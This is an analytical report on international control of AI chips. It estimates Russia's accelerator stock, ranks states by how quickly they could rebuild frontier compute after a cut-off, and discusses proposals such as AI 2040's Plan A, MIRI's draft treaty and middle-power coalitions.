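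An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences wants to go straight to EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* describes a plan to start with 40-nanometer chips in 2026 and get below 10 nanometers by 2037. The institute's deputy director, Nikolai Chkhalo, has argued that Russia can manage with slow machines because only the world's largest factories need ASML's speed. He has a point even for accelerators, since ten machines a tenth as fast as ASML's could print the whole fixed target in about four months. But Russia wouldn't have these machines until the late 2030s, and it would still lack the rest of a modern process.

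### How many accelerators Russia has

Nobody publishes a total for Russia's AI compute, so any estimate must start from the known clusters. Epoch AI lists two Yandex machines from 2021 with a combined 2,688 Nvidia A100s, or about 850 H100e. A third Yandex machine and two at Sber, the state-owned bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, bring the total to about 1,500 H100e. Moscow State University's newest supercomputer adds a few hundred at most.

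Together, these clusters amount to at most 0.3% of the fixed target, but the list is certainly incomplete. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. If it covered the same share of Russia's, the country's total would be 8,000 to 20,000 H100e.

Trade records suggest a similar range. Bloomberg found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia*. At least 998 of them contained H100s. With eight chips in each, those servers alone hold nearly 8,000 H100e, several times the total in all the known clusters.

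The trade has since shrunk. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the Russian AI company Kodik on "parallel imports", goods brought in without the maker's consent. Imports of GPU servers through this route fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six. Kodik may not see the whole market, and state buyers may have their own channels, but missing data would not easily explain so steep a fall.

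| Source of accelerators | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Servers from Shreya | 8,000 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| All other imports | 1,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 10,500 | 22,500 | 61,500 |
| Share of the fixed target | 1.6% | 3.4% | 9.3% |

The third row is mostly guesswork. The central figure assumes that 3,000 servers arrived in 2024 and 1,000 in all other years since the invasion, and that those not from Shreya average 4 H100e each. The high figure assumes 5,000 servers in 2024 and 2,500 in all other years, all as powerful as Shreya's. This row also has to cover Chinese accelerators, which Sber already uses in unknown numbers.

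On the central estimate, Russia has about half as much AI compute as companies have committed to India's main public program. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, or 8,000 H100e, roughly what Shreya shipped in five months. If Russia gathered those servers in one place, it could probably train a model of that size, but not one at the frontier of 2026. The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies can adapt existing models but can't train large ones from scratch therefore seems too strong.

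### Why the weapons trade does not scale

Russia has kept its missile and drone factories supplied with foreign chips throughout the war, but this doesn't show that it could get any chip it wanted, because weapons mostly use ordinary chips, many of which cost a few dollars. Distributors sell them by the million, cars and household appliances use the same types, and they work without the maker's help. bne IntelliNews notes that chips of 65 to 90 nanometers would suit Russia's military needs perfectly well.

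Reaching the fixed target for frontier compute would take 82,500 servers like Shreya's, 74 times as many as that company shipped. Each server weighs more than 100 kilograms, has a serial number and costs about $270,000, so together they would weigh over 8,000 tons and cost more than $22 billion. Before the invasion, Russia imported only about $1 billion worth of chips a year. About 1,040 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks would also be enough and would make a smaller load, but each rack needs liquid cooling and is much easier to keep track of than a server.

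The buyer would then need network equipment, spare parts and repair technicians. At the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, 660,000 H100s would have nearly 60,000 chip and memory faults a year, and Russian owners couldn't send the broken parts back.

China shows that smugglers can move servers in these quantities, but Chinese buyers have far more money and a large server industry to install and maintain what they buy. If Russia matched its 2024 peak of perhaps 16,000 H100e every year, it would need about 40 years to reach the fixed target. Its neighbors also buy too few chips to hide such a trade. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh bank, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If each has eight, the full order is about 6,000 H100e, less than 1% of the target.

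### Money, specialists and electricity

The Russian state could find $22 billion for AI if it gave AI high enough priority. That sum is about 1.9 trillion rubles, roughly a seventh of the planned 2026 defense budget and somewhat more than Sber's 2024 profit. It is also about ten times the size of Russia's entire server market, which CNews puts at 180 billion rubles. In practice, the war takes priority. Xpert.Digital cites a study that found that developers halted 38 data center projects in three years, and that the number under active construction fell by 41.6% between May 2023 and May 2026.

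The chip industry gets even less money. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that Sber paid $356 million for 41.9% of Element in January 2026. That price values Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, at $850 million, the cost of three or four EUV machines.

Many of the people who could have used the money have left Russia. The country's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry, were abroad, though most still worked for Russian companies. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) notes that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate outside the country. One is Nebius, a Dutch-based cloud company that grew out of Yandex and was set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. Epoch AI roughly estimates the compute of a data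 center Nebius planned in New Jersey at 380,000 H100e, which would be about 17 times as much as all of Russia has.

Russia has about 260 gigawatts of generating capacity, and the fixed target would use less than half a percent of it. But the power is often far from the data centers. Finding land for a 60-megawatt site near Moscow or St. Petersburg can take three years, according to The Russia Program, and in 2024 all Russian data centers together had grid connections for only about 2.6 gigawatts. Putin told a conference in November that shortages of electricity, power grids and components were becoming bottlenecks.

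Large data centers are also targets for Ukrainian drones. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that in October drones hit Sber and Yandex facilities with roughly 11% of the country's data center capacity, and that full repairs could take six months. Putin has since signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. Using servers abroad would keep them away from Ukrainian drones but put them under another government's control.

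### What China could supply, and at what price

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to ask for its most advanced chips. The talks were inconclusive, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Russia would join a long queue of buyers. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend 950PRs.

China could still double Russia's stock cheaply. That would take about 45,000 Ascend 950s, which is 3% of Huawei's output in 2026 and would cost around $900 million. Beijing could order that as a political favor. Reaching the fixed target would take most of Huawei's output for a year, and no Chinese government is likely to give that up while its own companies are short of chips.

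Fear of American sanctions restrains Huawei less than it restrains China's banks and chipmakers, because Washington has already cut Huawei off from most American technology. A stronger restraint is that Beijing gains little from making Russia more independent. China already buys Russian oil and gas at a discount, and it could ask for cheaper gas, military technology or diplomatic support in return for chips. At their May summit, Putin joined Xi in backing China's proposal for a global AI governance body.

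After the sale, Russia would also depend on Huawei every year for repairs, software and replacements, so Beijing could slow or stop Russia's AI work even without locks in the chips. If China became a keyholder and fitted locks to its exports, it would have formal control. In either case, Russia would be under the control of China instead of a group of keyholders.

### Sanctions as a test of shared control

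The best evidence for shared control from Russia's case is that denying a state accelerators can keep it far from the frontier, even when enforcement is imperfect. After almost five years of sanctions, Russia has about 1% of the compute a leading lab would have at the end of 2026 on the tripling path. Smugglers supplied it well for one year, and then the trade all but stopped.

Sanctions only partly explain Russia's lag. Russia was already far behind in 2021, and Kiselev blames its weak property rights and courts more than the embargo. Russia has also never made frontier compute its first priority. An earlier plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, described in Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, would have provided at most 150,000 H100e. A government that prioritized AI over a war might obtain several times as much compute under the same restrictions.

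The comparison is also weak because Russia had few chips when the cut-off began. We can learn almost nothing from sanctions on Russia about a state that already has hundreds of thousands of working accelerators on its soil when it leaves a custody regime. The sanctions are a better guide to a regime with locks, though they probably understate its strength because the servers that reached Russia had no locks.

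Neither sanctions nor locks would stop a state from using models others have trained. Some of Yandex's and Sber's models reportedly build on open Chinese ones, and T-Bank, a Russian digital bank, estimates that starting from an existing model costs up to 90% less than training from scratch. Keyholders who wanted to deny a state advanced AI, not just the means to train it, would also have to agree on which models anyone may publish.

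## The states compared: who could rebuild, and how fast

In almost five years of sanctions, Russia gathered about 3% of the fixed target of 660,000 H100e. TSMC's factories make that much in a week. The other states fall in between.

The table below compares the states on the five factors. Its last two columns estimate how many years each state would need to reach the fixed target with new chips, assuming working locks had disabled all its existing accelerators. "Suppliers sell" means foreign companies sell the state unlocked accelerators or what it needs to make its own.

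| State | Fabs | Capital | Talent | Energy | Smuggling | First missing step after a cut-off | Years if suppliers sell | Years after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medium | High | High | High | Untested | HBM | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| China | High | High | Medium | High | High | None, but HBM is scarce | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Taiwan | High | Medium | High | Low | Untested | HBM, apart from Micron's | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
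| South Korea | High | High | High | Medium | Untested | Packaging in volume | 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Japan | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Untested | A working leading-edge process | 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 |
| Netherlands | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Untested | A leading-edge fab | 1 to 3 | More than 10 |
| India | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | A leading-edge fab | 1 to 2 | More than 15 |
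| Gulf states | None | High | Low | High | Untested | Any modern fab | 1 to 2 | More than 15 |
| Russia | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Any modern fab | 2 to 4 | More than 15 |

The fab rating reflects how many steps of the chain a state can perform in volume. The energy rating accounts for imported fuel and crowded grids, since every state here could power the fixed target in normal times. Most of these states have never had a reason to smuggle accelerators, so nobody knows how good they would be at it.

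Whether suppliers sell matters more than any of the five factors. If they do, even Russia could reach the target in perhaps four years, and the differences between states depend on their place in the queue and how fast they can build data centers. After a cut-off, the estimates range from months to more than 15 years and closely follow the fab ratings. The Gulf states rate high on capital and energy but still tie for last, because neither money nor power can replace a fab.

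Taiwan's range after a cut-off may look too short. It assumes that TSMC still had the masks for a chip designed before locks existed and that the government seized Micron's memory plants.

### Four tiers

| Tier | States | If the regime relies on custody | If every chip has a working lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Could rebuild alone | United States, China | Already past the fixed target | 1 to 4 years |
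| 2. Could rebuild, but rely on a protector | Taiwan, South Korea | About a year or less | 0.5 to 5 years |
| 3. Most of a decade away, or more | Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU | Possible if they seize enough foreign-owned chips | 5 to more than 10 years |
| 4. Could only keep chips that others made | India, the Gulf states, Russia | The UAE from about 2028, India perhaps later, Russia no | More than 15 years |

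The most certain rankings are those of the bottom tier in chipmaking and the United States under custody. India and Russia are eight process generations behind the H100, and the Gulf has no fab to improve. In the United States, one-twentieth of the chips already in the country would be enough. China's ranking is nearly as certain. It is unclear how long its foreign machines would run without service, but China could probably reach the fixed target before they failed.

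The rankings in the middle of the table depend much more on judgment. Taiwan would rank first on manufacturing alone, but it is in the second tier because the consequences of using that capacity would make it very hard for its government to do so. South Korea's placement depends on Samsung's unpublished packaging capacity. Japan would move up a tier if Rapidus reached volume production before a break, and would stay where it is or slip if Rapidus can't make working SRAM.

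The UAE is the hardest state to rank. It belongs at the bottom with locks, but under custody it could have three times the fixed target on its soil in early 2028, more than South Korea is likely to have. It would still need US missile defenses to protect the chips.

### A model of rebuild time

A short formula shows what these estimates depend on. A state has rebuilt when its unlocked stock at the time of the break, plus everything it has made or bought since, reaches the target:

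S + P × (1 + g + g² + …) ≥ T

S is the starting stock, P is the first year's output, g is the factor by which output grows each year, and T is the target. The brackets hold one term for each year of production.

A state that starts with no stock, makes 100,000 H100e in its first year and doubles its output every year would have 700,000 after three years (100,000 + 200,000 + 400,000), just past the fixed target. That first-year output is a little less than Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

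A target that also started at 660,000 but grew 2.5-fold a year would be about 10.3 million by then. That growth rate is slower than the tripling path and roughly matches the growth in the world's output of AI computing power. Even so, the state never has more than 7% of the target, a share it reaches at the end of the second year before falling further behind.

| Change to the illustration | Years to reach the target |
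|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 |
| Starting stock of 300,000 H100e | 2.2 |
| Output triples each year | 2.3 |
| Output stays at 100,000 a year | 6.6 |
| Output halves each year | Never |
| Fixed target twice as high (1.32 million) | 3.8 |
| Target frozen at 17.8 million, the tripling path's level for the end of 2028 | 7.4 |

While output is doubling, the starting stock and the target have little effect on how long rebuilding takes. A starting stock of 300,000 shortens it by only nine months, and a target twice as high adds less than a year. If output is flat, the same target takes more than twice as long.

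The case where output halves each year is the most relevant to a cut-off, because fabs without parts and service make fewer chips each year. The total then approaches a ceiling, which in this example is 200,000 H100e. A state in this position can reach the fixed target only if it makes at least 330,000 H100e in the first year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 500,000 H100e in 2026 using Chinese memory of all kinds, not only HBM. China would therefore reach the target if it made about as many in its first year after a cut-off, but a state that had just opened its first leading-edge fab probably would not.

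The formula counts time from the first working chip, but most states would take longer to make that chip than to do everything that follows. India might not make one until the mid-2030s, even with its suppliers' help, and it would then hardly matter whether output doubled or tripled.

Whether a state could catch the moving target depends mostly on how fast its output grows. If output tripled every year while the target grew 2.5-fold a year, the state would catch up only in the fifteenth year. If output quadrupled every year, it would catch up in the seventh. A large starting stock only delays falling behind. Two million H100e, three times the fixed target, would keep a state ahead of the moving target for about 16 months. The American stock at the end of 2026, held under custody, would stay ahead of a single leading lab on the tripling path until about autumn 2029, even with no new chips.

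More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the compute needed to match the models of late 2025 halves every year, which is slower than published estimates of past progress. The state in the illustration would then match them in about 1.6 years instead of 2.9. Without adding any chips, India's main public program would have enough after four years and Russia after five. These states would have to learn the new methods, though, and they would still need many more chips to run a model for millions of users. Matching the leading labs' newest models would not get any easier, because those labs would use the better algorithms too.

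### How membership changes the tiers

The estimates for a cut-off assume that every important supplier takes part. If one stays outside the regime and keeps selling, some states could rebuild much sooner.

| Supplier outside the regime | What a leaving state could still get | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old or hidden chips | Nobody in particular |
| China | Ascends, some memory, rare earths | States on good terms with Beijing |
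| Taiwan | Finished accelerators | Any state with about $12 billion |
| South Korea | HBM | The United States and China |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers and tools | States with working fabs |
| Netherlands | Service and parts for lithography machines | States with working fabs, above all China |

A regime that included both the United States and China would cover the two countries that have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. A smaller state that left could not buy from either country. The regime's weakness is that its two most important members are also the two most able to leave. Leaving would hurt either of them only if it relied on the other and the other's suppliers.

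If shared control excludes China, the bottom tier changes most. If Huawei sold a friendly state 100,000 H100e in 2028, a tenth of what it could make with Chinese HBM, and doubled that amount every year, the illustration would apply exactly and the state would reach the fixed target in late 2030. Russia or Saudi Arabia could move up two tiers this way, but Beijing could stop the deliveries at any time, and Chinese companies would want the chips too.

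China is also a key supplier of raw materials. *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats, 2026) puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69.2% in 2024, compared with 11.5% for the United States. A regime without China would therefore find it harder to keep its factories supplied if Beijing retaliated.

However, leaving China out could make it harder for a state that broke away to catch up. The members would be unlikely to freeze their own compute while they had a rival to stay ahead of, so the state would be chasing labs that were still growing. If China were a member, they could all agree to a freeze, and the state would only have to reach the level at which they had stopped.

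Taiwan's absence would be the worst case for any regime, because TSMC could sell a departing state the whole fixed target from a week's production, as long as it kept getting memory. If South Korea stayed out instead, the United States would no longer lack HBM. Its rebuilding time might fall from two to four years to one or two, and packaging would be the next obstacle. Huawei could also put HBM in every Ascend for which SMIC can make processors. The Netherlands' absence would take longer to matter, because it would mainly keep other countries' existing machines running.

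### Who might align with whom

The Pax Silica partnership gives some evidence of how governments would align. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, and it had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined in June, the EU only after France dropped its opposition. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a separate joint statement between Taiwan and the United States.

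On November 15, 2026, ten of the partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive technologies together. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) names the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, the UAE and Qatar among them. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* reports that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later. China and Russia are not in the partnership, and Saudi Arabia did not sign the declaration.

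On this evidence, the easiest regime to assemble would include nearly every supplier except China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle". China launched its own AI cooperation organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would tell partners they can't belong to "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's.

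The Pax Silica declaration has required little of its signatories so far. It creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Companies in the partner countries also continue to supply China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in the servicing rules help Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. The partners have agreed to follow American leadership in keeping technology from leaking to others. Nothing in Pax Silica suggests that they would act against the United States, or that Washington would accept a lock on its own chips.

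### Whether only the United States and China matter

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development together, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a commentary by one of the scenario's contributors, describes a deal in which the two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of those to data centers that each side can audit. Controlling new chips is easy, according to the commentary, because every important chip company and factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries join later as observers who hardly vote, and the commentary describes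 even this role as a courtesy because "no other country really has the ability to do much with AI".

The view is mostly right about today's compute and the bottom half of the table. No state below the second tier could replace its chips within five years of a cut-off. The view is also right that Washington has strong leverage over its allies.

The argument is much less convincing for Taiwan and South Korea. Both could reach the fixed target within a few years, but their need for protection restrains them. A client state may start to doubt that protection if its protector makes a deal with the state it fears. Taiwan would have particular reason to worry if the United States and China made a deal over who may use the chips it makes. The United States and China also can't impose a cut-off by themselves, because the memory, photoresist and lithography machines come from other countries. They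 would need South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to enforce the deal, and governments that enforce a deal usually want a vote in it.

Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced. The untraced 1.5% would have been about 330,000 H100e at the end of 2025, half the fixed target, but about 860,000 a year later, which exceeds the target. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about open questions in the scenario, quote a more specific estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100e, more than twice the fixed target.

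The scenario accepts this because it puts more weight on the frontier. At the end of 2028, a leading lab on the tripling path would have about 12 times as much compute as the median hidden stock. The commentary reports the scenario's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is plausible only if the rest of the world keeps its lead in compute and the best algorithms stay out of the project's reach.

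Critics doubt that Washington and Beijing would agree at all. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to win over Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would reject. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how each side could watch and destroy the other's compute but not how they would make decisions together. Proposals for shared control also leave this out. Plan A also assumes that the United States makes only good choices, so it does not test what happens if the strongest member leaves.

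### MIRI's plan for states outside an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty inspired the custody regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, also starts with the US and China but is more concerned about other states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by a US-China council, which could later admit states with special leverage over AI. They warn that without global enforcement, the next closest actor would undermine the deal, probably in "a couple of years".

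Whether that warning is right depends on the suppliers. If they keep selling, nearly every state in the table could reach the fixed target in two or three years. If they stop, only Taiwan and perhaps South Korea could reach it that soon. In a separate essay, MIRI says much the same about suppliers and names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members alongside the two great powers.

MIRI proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside the agreement, while making membership attractive by giving members access to supervised computing clusters. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft article from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that members could make and own chips without provoking a response from other states, and suggests that non-members could lose the right to rent chips or use AI models remotely. A state that kept pursuing superintelligence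 would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A member that wanted to withdraw would have 12 months to help neutralize its own chip clusters.

The evidence in the table supports denying chips, but MIRI's argument about aging chips is weaker. MIRI expects a non-member's stock to lose value as chips break and become obsolete, but under a worldwide halt the frontier would not advance, so old chips would keep their value until they failed. At the fault rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a stock would take about seven years to halve, even if every fault destroyed a chip.

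A bigger difficulty is that MIRI's limits are far below the frontier. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. About 150 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could do that in 100 days, and the fixed target could do it in about half an hour. Every state in the table, including Russia, already has enough chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because better algorithms keep raising what a given run can achieve. But with a limit this low, rebuild times offer little protection against a state that only wants to break it. Enforcing the agreement therefore depends on finding small clusters of existing chips and deterring their owners.

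MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with a state that pursues forbidden technology. The examples are discouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Frontier compute should be easier to deny to such a state, since it takes hundreds of thousands of products that only a few companies can make. But a government willing to endure sanctions might resist for a long time with the chips it already has.

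### Middle powers together

The comparison so far assumes that each state rebuilds alone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, and the table supports this. But a group of middle powers could pool what they have. Taiwan has the logic fabs and packaging lines, South Korea has the memory, Japan has the photoresist and many of the tools, and the Netherlands and Germany make most of the EUV machine. The Gulf states could pay for it all and supply power.

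Only Taiwan and South Korea are essential in the short run. With Korean memory, TSMC could make about 3 million H100e a month at its late-2026 rate. The two countries could meet the fixed target in about a week of production and the moving target for the end of 2028 in about six months. No other combination of states outside the two great powers could reach the moving target. If Japan and the Netherlands joined them, the fabs would also keep their photoresist and much of their service.

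The coalition would still depend on the United States for the EUV light source, the main design software and many etching and inspection tools. Those gaps would hurt after a year or two, not in the first six months. Chip designs might be a problem sooner, because American companies design most of the accelerators TSMC makes. If those chips had locks, the coalition would have to go back to older masks or expand production of a chip such as South Korea's Rebel100. It would also need about 9 gigawatts of power and new buildings, which would take longer to provide than the chips.

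Under custody, a coalition could also pool the accelerators its members already have. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that existing and planned computing capacity in Europe and other middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. This matches the difference between the two targets.

Recent plans fit that assessment. Japan's Noetra initiative is a group of companies developing AI for robots and industry. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which would provide around 240,000 H100e, over a third of the fixed target. Brookings reports that the EU opened a tender in July for up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. The EU total would be about $35 billion, roughly a twentieth of what five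 American companies may spend in 2026.

The engineering case for a coalition is therefore strong, and the objection to treating each state separately is sound, but the political case is weak for now. Brookings argues that middle powers should work together to preserve some choice, not to match the great powers, and expects Washington to resist even that. Washington could put conditions on GPU licenses, add restrictions to cloud contracts, use its tariff powers over chips or use its security relationships as leverage. Taiwan and South Korea would risk their defense, while the Netherlands would risk mainly trade, so Washington could try to win over one government at a time.

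Anyone trying to stop a coalition from rebuilding frontier compute outside shared control would need to win over only one or two of its members. If South Korea withdrew, the coalition would lose most of its memory chips, and if Taiwan withdrew, it would lose most of its processors and packaging. Each essential member would have a veto over the others' chips, much as keyholders do under shared control, so a government that joined to escape shared control would still be subject to a form of it.
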